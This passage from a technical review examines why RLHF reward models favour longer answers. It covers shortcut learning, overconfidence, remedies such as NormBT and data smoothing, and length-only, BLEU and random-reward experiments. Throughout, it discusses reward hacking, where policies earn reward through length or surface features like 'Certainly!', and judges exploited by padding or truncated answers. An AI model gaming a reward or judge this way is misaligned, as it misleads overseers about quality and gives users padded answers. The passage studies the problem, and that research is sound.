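On WebGPT, learning length first would barely slow the learning of quality. Starvation becomes serious only when length predicts the label for nearly every pair, as the linear coordinate did in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

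Exaggerating length would not by itself cause starvation either. If a WebGPT reward model gave the longer answer a margin of 3 in every pair, the average bracket would still be 0.45, because the model would be badly wrong about the 44.3% of pairs that the shorter answer won. The bracket becomes small for every pair only if the model also fits those exceptions, for instance by memorising them over repeated epochs. Shah and colleagues' networks did memorise most of the exceptions in their data.

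Length could also be decisive in only part of the data, such as pairs in which one answer is nearly empty. Suppose the longer answer wins 95.3% of the time in a tenth of the pairs and 51.3% of the time in the rest, which is still 55.7% overall. A model that could recognise the first group would learn little about quality from it, but the average bracket across all pairs would be 0.46, because starvation would be mostly limited to that group.

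### Separable data and coloured digits

Pezeshki and colleagues found that a network can ignore one feature when another is enough to classify every example. They trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard ways of preventing overfitting corrected this.

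When one feature separates the data, a network can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing that feature's weight, which leaves almost no gradient for the others. Preference labels are rarely separable by length. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the loss on such labels has a minimum, and a feature the network learns slowly can still catch up.

Pezeshki and colleagues also used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. An ordinary network scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data.

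The low test score does not show that the network overused colour. If the two training parts are the same size, colour is right 85% of the time, which gives it log-odds of 1.73, compared with 1.10 for shape. The best predictor for the training data would therefore follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and it would score 10% on the test, below the network's 23.7%. The network's training score was also higher than the 85% possible from colour alone, so it had memorised some of the exceptions.

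The network did exaggerate colour in another way, by being overconfident. When shown a coloured image with no digit, it was almost completely certain of its answer, although colour had been wrong about 15% of the time in training. Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large outputs, which raised the test score to 68.4% but lowered the training score to 70.0%. The penalised network therefore relied on colour less than the training labels justified, which is useful if colour is known to be spurious but does more than correct the exaggeration.

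### When the group is easier to recognise than the class

Hall and colleagues tested how the difficulty of recognising a feature affects amplification. They randomly divided the categories of an image collection into a positive and a negative class, then inverted the colours of some images to create two groups. In one experiment, they inverted 80% of the negative images and 20% of the positive ones. Inversion was easy to recognise and unrelated to what an image showed.

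Amplification was strongest early in training and declined as the network learned to recognise the objects, though it rose slightly towards the end. The network first became accurate on images whose group matched their class, and improved only slowly on the exceptions. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making inversion the class and the object the group, the network showed less bias than its labels early in training.

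They also blended two photographs into one image, where the first photograph determined the class and the second determined the group. Amplification was negative when the class photograph was much clearer than the group photograph. It became positive and grew as the group photograph came to dominate.

For a reward model, the group would be which answer is longer and the class would be which answer is better. A padded answer with a subtle error would resemble a blend in which the group is easy to see and the class is faint. The analogy suggests that reward models would favour length most on questions where quality is hard for them to detect. That fits the RM-Bench results, in which the 2024 Skywork model could barely detect programming errors and usually scored the longer, formatted wrong answer higher.

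Part of the early amplification comes from counting only the predicted class. A calibrated network that had learned only about inversion would classify every inverted image as negative and show an amplification of 0.20. The experiment is better evidence of which feature the network learns first than of how strongly it uses that feature.

The bias in the experiment was also much stronger than the preference for length in most preference data. Unbiased labels produced no amplification, and amplification generally grew with the bias until the bias was nearly complete. The experiment's labels were also reliable, whereas people often disagree about which of two answers is better. And unlike inversion, length can contribute to quality.

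Finally, Hall and colleagues trained their networks for 500 epochs, while reward models usually train for one. If reward models learn in the same order, training might end while length still dominates. But reward models are pretrained, which gives them a head start on quality that Hall and colleagues' networks did not have.

### Many weak cues pointing the same way

A reward model could also give length too much weight through the many small cues that accompany it. Leino and colleagues found a similar effect in logistic regression trained by gradient descent. Their generated data had two equally common classes, one strong feature pointing to each class, and many weak features all pointing to the same class. In one series of runs, the weak features had ten times the variance of the strong ones, so the ideal weight on each weak feature was a tenth of that on a strong one.

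With few training examples, the classifier gave the weak features more weight than the best classifier would. Each error was small, but together they made it predict one class too often, when the best classifier would have predicted both equally often. The excess weight shrank as the number of examples grew. Some runs had 256 weak features and only 100 examples, so the classifier had enough weights to fit every label, and in that case the weights can grow without limit.

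In preference data, the weak features might be the number of sentences, the number of examples and the presence of a closing summary. If each slightly predicts the chosen answer and the model gives it a little too much weight, all the errors favour longer answers. A large reward model has thousands of internal features, so it could give too much weight to many of them even when trained on tens of thousands of pairs.

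But Leino and colleagues' weak features were independent within each class, whereas the cues that accompany length largely repeat the same information. When cues overlap like this, the data can determine their combined weight fairly well even if each separate weight is uncertain. The errors in the separate weights may then mostly cancel, which would leave the overall weight on length about right.

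Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, also find that in a simplified model, having more features than examples can increase amplification, and stopping training at the right time can reduce it. However, they measure amplification by the difference in error between two groups of people, not by how much the model relies on a feature.

### Distance between answers in reward models

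The idea that reward models learn length before quality is still mostly an inference from these other tasks. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about reward model training, but it covers the size of each update, not the order in which the models learn features.

The internal state that a reward model's final layer turns into a score is a long list of numbers, called the answer's representation h. The size of a pair's update to that layer is

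[1 − σ(margin)] × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

The first factor is the model's error on the pair, and the second is the distance between its representations of the two answers. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, it learns more from the pair whose answers it represents as further apart. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues prove only that an upper limit on the gradient grows with distance, but the gradients they measured also rose with distance when the error was held fixed.

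Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs in RewardBench had the smallest distances between representations and the weakest gradients. Two programs that differ by a single mistake can have nearly the same representation, while a refusal and a harmful answer are far apart. This resembles a difference in availability, because features that change the representation more produce larger updates. If length changes the representation more than correctness does, the weight on length will grow faster. Xie and colleagues did not isolate length, so their results do not establish that this happens.

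The distance between a pair's two answers affects how quickly a reward model learns from that pair, but it changes the final weights only if the model can't represent the true probabilities or stops training too soon. Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which divides each pair's loss by this distance and multiplies it by a running average of such distances. This scaling is the same whichever answer won, so if the model can represent the true probabilities, the same weights minimize the loss with or without it.

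In practice, NormBT helped mostly on reasoning. Across two starting models and two training sets, it raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points and average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Xie and colleagues also tested one pair of reward models on RM-Bench. The last two columns show the same rough estimates as before, calculated from their scores.

| Training loss | Easy | Normal | Hard | Spotting errors | Pull of style |
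|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 84.6% | 59.5% | 29.5% | 0.39 | 1.29 |
| NormBT | 83.8% | 60.7% | 32.5% | 0.43 | 1.19 |

The effect of style fell by only about 8%, so unequal distances probably explain little of this model's preference for style. The test is not conclusive, because NormBT changes the size of a pair's update but not its direction. If two answers differ mainly in length, the model still learns mainly about length from the pair.

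In two comparisons, the larger reward model favored surface features less than the smaller one, whereas Hermann and colleagues found that depth increases shortcut bias. In Bu and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, the larger Vicuna model's rewards correlated less with length than the smaller one's. On RM-Bench, the larger of the two Skywork-V2 models built on Qwen3 was better at spotting errors and less influenced by style. Quality may be more available to larger language models, which would reduce the advantage of length. But these are only two pairs of models, and a lower correlation with length can also mean that the model has learned more about everything else.

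Evaluating copies of a reward model saved at intervals during its first epoch would directly test the order of learning. If the model learns length before quality, the average probability it gives to the longer answer should soon reach the share of pairs in which the longer answer was labeled better, while its accuracy on pairs of equal length is still rising.

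## Do overconfident fits and repeated epochs inflate feature weights?

Overconfident fits and repeated epochs can inflate the weight on length, but they probably inflate the weight on quality by about the same factor. The reward model's predicted probabilities would then be too extreme, but the weight on length relative to quality would stay about the same.

### Why one label per pair invites overconfidence

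If 100 people compare the same two answers and 56 prefer the longer one, the loss is lowest at a reward margin of ln(56/44), or about 0.24. Widening the margin further raises the loss on the 44 opposing labels by more than it lowers the loss on the other 56. But most preference pairs have only one label, so no opposing label limits the margin. A network that can fit such a pair individually can always lower its loss by widening the margin.

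| Margin | Average loss, 56 wins in 100 | Loss, a single win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.24 | 0.686 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0.753 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 1.369 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 4.400 | 0.00005 |

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out what this does to a policy. With a KL penalty of β, the best policy satisfies

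π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

If people always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then never writes B, however strong the KL penalty β is. This can happen even when people disagree, because a small sample of labels may be unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time, and with only one labeller per pair, the labels are always unanimous.

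Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues apply this argument mainly to DPO, which has no separate reward model. They observe that reward models are usually underfit in practice, because regularisation keeps the rewards from growing towards infinity. Singhal and colleagues' reward models match this description, since most of their training pairs had margins close to zero.

### Scale and relative weight

Suppose overfitting multiplies every reward by c. The policy's objective becomes

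c · r − β · log(π/π₀) = c · [r − (β/c) · log(π/π₀)]

which has the same best policy as the original reward with the penalty divided by c. Take two equally good answers that the starting model is equally likely to write, and give the longer one a margin of 0.23. With β at 0.2, the best policy writes the longer answer about three times as often as the shorter one. If every reward doubles, it writes the longer answer about ten times as often. The developer could reverse this by doubling β. As in the earlier WebGPT example, neither best-of-n sampling nor the correlation with length would be any different.

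A change in the relative weights of features is harder to undo than a change in their overall scale. If a reward model gives 1.0 for better quality and 0.6 for greater length, a short, better answer beats a long, worse one by 0.4. Doubling both weights widens the gap to 0.8, but doubling only the weight on length makes the worse answer win by 0.2, and no KL penalty can restore the original order.

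Comparing length's effect on the log-odds in the labels and in the model, as described earlier, would detect either problem without distinguishing them. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, can help tell them apart. The researcher divides all the margins by the single number that gives the lowest loss on held-out pairs, then measures length's effect again. Any exaggeration that remains can't come from a reward that is too large overall.

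### From InstructGPT to current practice

A reward model can see the same answer several times in one epoch. Ouyang and colleagues had up to nine answers per prompt, so each answer could appear in eight pairs. When they shuffled the pairs, each answer could update the network eight separate times, and the reward model overfitted within one pass. Grouping each prompt's pairs together stopped the overfitting and considerably improved both accuracy and loss on validation data. The improvement in accuracy suggests that overfitting had changed which answers the model scored higher, as well as how confident it was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that averaging the loss over a prompt's pairs also prevents a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as one with six.

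One epoch is still common. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* both use it. The latter also chose its learning rate by the logistic loss on 512 held-out comparisons. Choosing by this loss guards against overconfidence better than choosing by accuracy, because doubling every margin leaves accuracy unchanged. *RLBFF* (2025) limits its scalar reward models to one epoch because Bradley–Terry models are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch". But *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites several recent reward models that did well with two or more, and its own experiments try one to three.

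In more recent work by Verhoeven and colleagues, training loss fell sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the models began to see the same pairs again. This drop indicates memorisation, because the general features of good answers don't suddenly become easier to recognise when a new epoch starts. The pattern persisted in five ten-epoch runs on PRISM, even though the researchers trained only about 2% as many parameters as the full network contains, using a method that usually leads to less memorisation than full training.

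They also used a penalty that encourages rewards to average zero. This penalty does little to prevent overconfidence, because rewards of 5 and −5 average zero, as do rewards of 0.5 and −0.5.

### How memorising pairs can double the weight on length

A simplified calculation shows how memorisation could inflate the weight on length. It splits the margin on each training pair into a shared part, which depends on which answer is longer, and a memorised part, which affects only that pair. It assumes that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the pairs, as in WebGPT. It also assumes that each pair's memorised part grows in proportion to the slope of its loss, while the shared weight adjusts quickly enough to keep the total upward and downward pulls on it equal.

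The slopes are larger for pairs in which the shorter answer won, so the model memorises those exceptions faster. Once it has partly memorised them, they do less to hold down the weight on length, and that weight rises.

| Probability given to the label, longer answer won | Probability given to the label, shorter answer won | Margin for the longer answer in new pairs | Predicted chance that it wins |
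|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 44% | 0.23 | 55.7% |
| 76% | 70% | 0.27 | 56.7% |
| 89% | 87% | 0.36 | 58.9% |
| 96% | 95% | 0.46 | 61.4% |

By the last row, the margin for length has doubled, although the labels are the same. This exaggeration of the raw association comes entirely from fitting the same pairs too closely.

But a quality feature would grow in much the same way. If the better answer wins 73.1% of the time, its calibrated margin is 1.00. The same total amount of memorisation raises that margin to 1.91. This 91% increase is close to the 102% increase for length, so almost all of the effect is a change of scale.

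Real networks don't memorise pairs this independently, because fitting one pair also changes the scores of others. In Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on new pairs fell by two to three points after the first epoch, which uniform scaling can't explain. Memorised noise could explain the drop by changing the scores of new pairs, without favouring length.

Further training can also reduce the relative weight on length by giving the model time to learn quality. In the earlier example where labellers ignored length, the weight on length rose to about 0.23 and then returned to zero. Extra epochs could therefore make a model more confident but less dependent on length.

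### Measuring length during training

The available experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Singhal and colleagues left out the first epoch and averaged each pair's margin over several later ones, which hides any trend. Verhoeven and colleagues compared pairs the models had trained on with pairs they had not, rather than comparing epochs.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) comes closer. It uses a small additional model to fit the relationship between length and reward, and plots the fitted curve at different steps in training. A steepening curve would not by itself show that the weight on length had grown relative to the weight on quality, because the curve also steepens when all the rewards grow in magnitude.

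For their main results, Singhal and colleagues trained ordinary reward models for only one or two epochs, and the correlations between reward and length were already between 0.55 and 0.72. This limits how much repeated epochs can explain. Overconfidence that scales every reward equally can't explain those correlations.

### Iterative data smoothing

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces overfitting to rare comparisons. In its example, answer A has a true reward of 1, and B and C both have 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. C has a 0.27 probability of winning that comparison. If it does, the reward that minimises the loss puts C infinitely far above A, and a policy trained on that reward would choose C.

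Their remedy changes the labels during training. After each epoch, it replaces each label with a mixture of the old label and the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − s) · old label + s · predicted probability

The chosen answer's label starts at 1 and moves towards the model's predicted probability that this answer wins. The weight on that prediction, s, was 0.7 in the experiments with language models. If the model gives the chosen answer a 60% chance of winning, the label becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The reward margin that best fits the pair is then 0.94, whereas with a label of 1 it would be infinite. For common comparisons, the model learns the reward before the labels move far, but for rare ones, the labels move towards one half before the model learns much from them.

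Zhu and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting the process eventually makes every reward equal and every label one half, so it has to stop before then. In practice, they returned at the end of each epoch to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

To test the method, they relabelled a collection of Anthropic dialogues using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs. With data smoothing, it continued to fall until training converged. Policies trained on the ordinary reward began to lose true reward, as scored by the 6-billion-parameter model, within a few thousand steps, while those trained on the smoothed reward kept improving. For both methods, they used the reward model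 checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, so the ordinary reward models had the benefit of early stopping.

These results show less overfitting but don't establish that reliance on length also fell. If the large model itself scored long answers higher, a policy could have raised its "true" reward by writing more.

The method could even preserve an exaggerated preference for length. Suppose longer answers won 55.7% of the pairs, but after one epoch the model gives them an average 70% chance of winning. The new labels would favour the longer answer by 0.3 × 55.7% + 0.7 × 70%, or 65.7%. In the next epoch, the model would train on most of the exaggeration as if it had come from the labellers. When the model gives a chosen answer less than a 29% chance, the new label favours the rejected one, which could happen to short answers that people preferred. If the model's average matched the 55.7%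 in the labels, smoothing would leave the overall preference for length unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting to variance in the preference data and acknowledge that bias may also contribute. Their method addresses variance, not biases such as a consistent preference for long answers.

### Remedies that reduce confidence

Ordinary label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with a fixed value such as 0.9, so the best margin for a single pair is 2.2 instead of infinity. On average, it affects feature weights the same way as randomly flipping 10% of the labels, which shrinks the weights on length and quality by similar factors.

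Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, called IPO (identity preference optimisation), for training policies directly. It penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target. With the margin scaled as in DPO, the target is ½ for every pair. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this weakens the training signal from easy pairs, whose true margin exceeds ½, and strengthens it for hard ones. Applied to a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the loss is lowest when

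θ = ½Σ⁻¹μ

The small-margin solution for the Bradley–Terry loss was 2Σ⁻¹μ, exactly four times as large. Each feature keeps its share of the total.

The next table compares these remedies with early stopping and a limit on the size of the weights. It uses the earlier example in which labellers care only about quality but the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs.

| Training method | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
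|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss, fully trained | 1.00 | 0 |
| Label smoothing to 0.9 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Squared loss with a target of ½ | 0.23 | 0 |
| Stopping early, when length peaks | about 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Limiting the weights' overall size to 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Early stopping and the limit both reduce confidence, but they also attribute some of the effect of quality to length. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result about early stopping in an example with three answers, A, B and C. After one step of training, each answer's reward depends only on its wins minus its losses. A has about 462 more wins than losses, so it ranks first even if it lost its one comparison with C. Early stopping therefore protects against rare accidents. But B has about 462 more losses than wins, so it falls far below C although the two are equally good. Frequent associations have the most influence this early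 in training, and a preference for longer answers is one of the most frequent in many datasets.

The table assumes that the model can measure quality perfectly and that training reaches the lowest loss, except in the case of early stopping. Limiting margins can do more than the table shows when a network would otherwise stop learning about a useful feature. Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large outputs had this effect with coloured digits. A similar penalty might help a reward model that had learned little about quality, though length rarely predicts preferences as well as colour predicted the digits' labels.

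Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, reduce errors that differ between models. Averaging the scores will cancel much of the noise if each model has memorised different accidents in the data. But if all the models overvalue length by the same amount, both the average and the lowest score, a more cautious choice, will overvalue it just as much. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward without giving better answers.

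## How much of RLHF's gain does a length-only reward reproduce?

Singhal and colleagues trained models on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD with a reward that measured only length, and the models improved about as much as they did with a learned reward model. The experiments used small models from 2023, and language models judged the results. Experiments on newer models suggest that reinforcement learning can improve answers without making them longer.

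### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues began with supervised models, which had learned to imitate example answers. They trained each one with PPO using the learned reward model, then repeated the training with this reward instead:

R = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length earns a reward of 1, and one that is 50% too long or too short earns 0.5. Neither the prompt nor the answer's content affects the reward. The KL penalty kept its usual coefficient of 0.04.

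Each policy then answered 500 held-out prompts per task. AlpacaFarm, which simulates human annotators with 12 versions of OpenAI models and prompts, compared these answers with the supervised model's. A policy that had not improved would win 50% of the time. The last column shows the length-only reward's gain over 50% divided by the learned reward's gain.

| Dataset | Target length in tokens | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Share of the gain reproduced |
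|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 156 | 58% | 56% | 75% |
| Stack | 250 | 58% | 59% | 113% |
| RLCD | 120 | 63% | 64% | 108% |

Averaged over the three tasks, each reward raised the win rate by 9.7 points. The share of the gain that the length-only reward reproduces on each task is much less certain. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the share for WebGPT could be from 20% to 130% even if the learned reward's gain were exactly 8 points.

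The two policies could have equal win rates against the supervised model without being equally good. One might give more correct answers and the other fuller ones, and a judge comparing them directly could still clearly prefer one.

### Longer text is not enough

Singhal and colleagues added two controls. In one, they took eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest. In the other, they trained on the length-only reward without a KL penalty. Each cell gives the win rate and the average length in tokens.

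| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 50%, 100 tokens | 50%, 203 tokens | 50%, 59 tokens |
| Learned reward | 58%, 230 tokens | 58%, 257 tokens | 63%, 94 tokens |
| Length-only reward | 56%, 118 tokens | 59%, 252 tokens | 64%, 98 tokens |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53%, 167 tokens | 58%, 248 tokens | 51%, 163 tokens |
| Longest of eight answers | 48%, 141 tokens | 57%, 249 tokens | 52%, 117 tokens |

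On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than the length-only policy's answer but won less often, so training must have improved something besides length. On Stack, choosing the longest answer gained 7 points and the length-only policy gained 9, so length may explain most of the improvement there.

The longest-of-eight control may select answers that ramble or repeat themselves. If the judges like length but dislike rambling, the two effects could cancel, and a win rate near 50% would hide their preference for length.

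Removing the KL penalty halved the gain on WebGPT and nearly eliminated it on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, because the supervised model would rarely write it. The policy then has to reach the target length by adding description, which judges like. On this account, the length-only reward works because the supervised model can already write fuller answers.

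The RLCD policy trained without the penalty also overshot its 120-token target by 43 tokens. Training on WebGPT and RLCD cut answers off at 156 tokens, but evaluation allowed 256. A policy that had learned to write until the limit could therefore have written much longer answers during evaluation, and training had never scored any text past token 156.

### Reward gained at the same length

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much the learned reward rose among answers of similar length. They sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and, within each group, subtracted the supervised model's average reward from the PPO policy's. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the non-length reward gain:

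non-length reward gain = Σ (share of answers in group) × (average PPO reward − average supervised reward)

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at the same length | Share of total | Share with a KL penalty three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers, and only an estimated 2.0% came from higher reward at the same length. That estimate relies on few comparisons, since the supervised and PPO answers barely overlapped in length. Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with a larger KL penalty because it kept the lengths closer together. The share rose to 15.1%, but mainly because the total gain fell to 0.20. The gain at the same length was 0.03, almost the same as before.

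More than half of Stack's reward gain came from something other than length. This is the highest share, partly because Stack's answers were already near the 256-token limit and could not grow much. Yet the length-only policy won just as often, so either the judges didn't value those other improvements, or the length-only policy made up for them in other ways.

These shares don't establish that the rest of the gain came from rewarding length itself. If a reward model counted correct facts and ignored length, a policy could learn to write answers twice as long with twice as many facts. Answers of the same length would contain as many facts as before, so the non-length gain would be zero even though the reward model gives no weight to length. Comparing answers of similar length can also mean comparing answers to different questions, because the supervised model probably writes long answers mostly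 for questions that need them.

### Matching the reward model without exaggeration

The share of RLHF's gain that a length-only reward reproduces is weak evidence of whether the learned reward exaggerates length. The calibrated WebGPT reward described earlier exaggerates nothing, since its predictions match the labels exactly. But its only input is which answer is longer, so another reward for length could reproduce its entire effect on a policy. A reward model that greatly exaggerated length could still easily beat a length-only reward if it also scored good answers higher.

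The reward gains allow a rough check of whether the reward models exaggerate length. On WebGPT, a reward gain of about 0.80 came with 130 extra tokens, or 0.006 per token. The longer answer won 55.7% of pairs. If the rewards are log-odds, the per-token gain would match that win rate only if the two answers in a typical training pair differed by about 37 tokens. The equivalent difference is 51 tokens for Stack and 27 for RLCD. Answers average 169 tokens in WebGPT, 236 in Stack and 45 in RLCD.

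If typical pairs differ by more than these amounts, the reward models raise their scores with length faster than the labels justify. But the slope also reflects any better content in the longer answers, and the inputs are approximate. For example, the average rewards that Singhal and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper imply a total gain of 0.70 on WebGPT instead of 0.82.

### Judges that like long answers

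Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated annotators may themselves favour length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how large such a preference can be. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the win rate more than PPO did on any of Singhal and colleagues' tasks, although the judges and models were different.

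To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a regression similar to the one for Chatbot Arena:

log-odds(model wins) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ

The θ terms are the strengths of the model and the baseline. The φ term is the effect of length, and its tanh makes each further increase in length matter less. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. Setting the length difference to zero gives the regression's predicted win rate for answers of equal length.

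After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for a real improvement was modest (p = 0.07). Open models that had gone through RLHF fell the most in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models' developers having exploited the judge's preference for length.

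A length-controlled win rate is still an estimate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's rate from 23% to 29% by asking the model for answers of different lengths. Dubois and colleagues also found that a developer could cheat by cutting off a model's bad answers after a few characters, because the regression then attributes their losses to their shortness. This raised one win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and limiting the size of φ lowered it only to 12.2%.

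As with the Arena regression, the correction can also remove real improvements that make answers longer. Applying it to Singhal and colleagues' policies would show how much of their advantage depends on length, but wouldn't separate padding from those improvements.

### Rewarding overlap with a reference answer

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward model with BLEU, a score designed for machine translation. BLEU counts how many of an answer's sequences of one to four words also occur in a reference answer, and lowers the score if the answer is shorter than the reference. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

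For comparison, they ran GRPO with a Skywork reward model from 2024 and, on two of the three starting models, with random rewards. GPT-4.1 mini judged the policies on four sets of prompts. The scores below are averages over those sets, and the last column is again one gain divided by the other.

| Starting model | Before training | Random reward | BLEU reward | Learned reward | Share of the gain reproduced by BLEU |
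|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | – | 32.2 | 31.6 | 124% |

Verhoeven and colleagues cite this result beside the length-only experiment as a case of simple, surface-level metrics replacing a reward model. But BLEU has a large advantage over length because it compares each answer with a good answer to the same question. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a response gets credit for saying the world's population was 6.1 billion in 2000, because the reference answer gives the same figure. A length-only reward would be just as high if the figure were wrong.

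On the Qwen models, the learned reward won with shorter answers than BLEU. Its 7B policy averaged 554 tokens, compared with 686 for the BLEU policy, and its 3B policy averaged 701, compared with 922. On Llama, its answers were longer, averaging 764 tokens compared with 578 for BLEU. Across the models, 85% to 91% of the learned-reward policies' answers used Markdown, compared with 62% to 71% for BLEU, and this formatting may have influenced the judge in their favor.

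Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B policies. One judged the BLEU policy's answer at least as good as the other answer in 67.5% of pairs, and the other co-author did so in 52.5%. This measure counts every tie in BLEU's favour, so two equally good policies would score above 50%.

Chang and colleagues also tested a length rule against human preferences, using about 900 Chatbot Arena votes without ties. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with people 65.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the reward model they used for training. The length rule achieved more than half of the reward model's advantage over random guessing. Longer answers won more often in this sample than in any of Singhal and colleagues' datasets.

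### Random rewards

A policy can improve even when its reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards reproduced nearly three quarters of that gain, about the same share as a length-only reward did on WebGPT.

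Their explanation is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours behaviour that is already likely. Before training, the model worked through 65% of problems by writing code that it didn't run, and its answers tended to be correct more often when it did this. After training with uninformative rewards, it wrote code for more than 90% of problems. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which lacked such a habit, often didn't improve.

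Other researchers dispute how much the result means. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test. It also cites evidence that the model had already seen the older test, MATH-500. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the wording for 54.6% of the test, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that the trained model should at least outperform the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even when the model has not seen the test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes the gains to useful behaviour that the starting model can already produce.

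This complicates the length-only result, because PPO limits its updates in a similar way. PPO could have produced some of the improvement under any reward, by making the supervised model's usual behaviour more consistent. Running PPO with random rewards on the same three tasks would measure this effect. Chang and colleagues' random-reward runs suggest the effect is small for ordinary instructions, since one model gained a single point and the other got worse.

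After training on BLEU, the two Qwen models in their experiment began 27.1% and 51.6% of their answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the reference answers contain the word. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight tendency from pretraining. It is therefore risky to infer a reward model's preferences from a policy's habits, since a policy can apparently acquire a surface feature that its reward barely encourages.

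### Newer models

Singhal and colleagues also trained larger reward models, based on Llama 2 13B, but accuracy rose only slightly. This suggests that modest increases in size would not have changed the result. Evidence from more recent models is indirect because it comes from training with learned rewards instead of a reward based only on length.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test judged by a language model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the reward by length raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Its gains were comparable to or larger than those of ordinary GRPO, so the extra thousand tokens contributed little or nothing. The ordinary run still shows that training on the learned reward could make a policy's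 answers much longer.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained with an improved reward model beat one trained with a simpler reward model in 52.3% of comparisons and lost in 39.4%, averaged over four judges. The winning policy also wrote shorter answers, which is hard to explain if reward models help mainly by encouraging length.

Reasoning models' outputs can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to what the reward model favors. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that output length increased rapidly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. The reward model was given only the final answer, so it could not have directly rewarded the length of that reasoning.

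## What do attempted repairs reveal about the cause?

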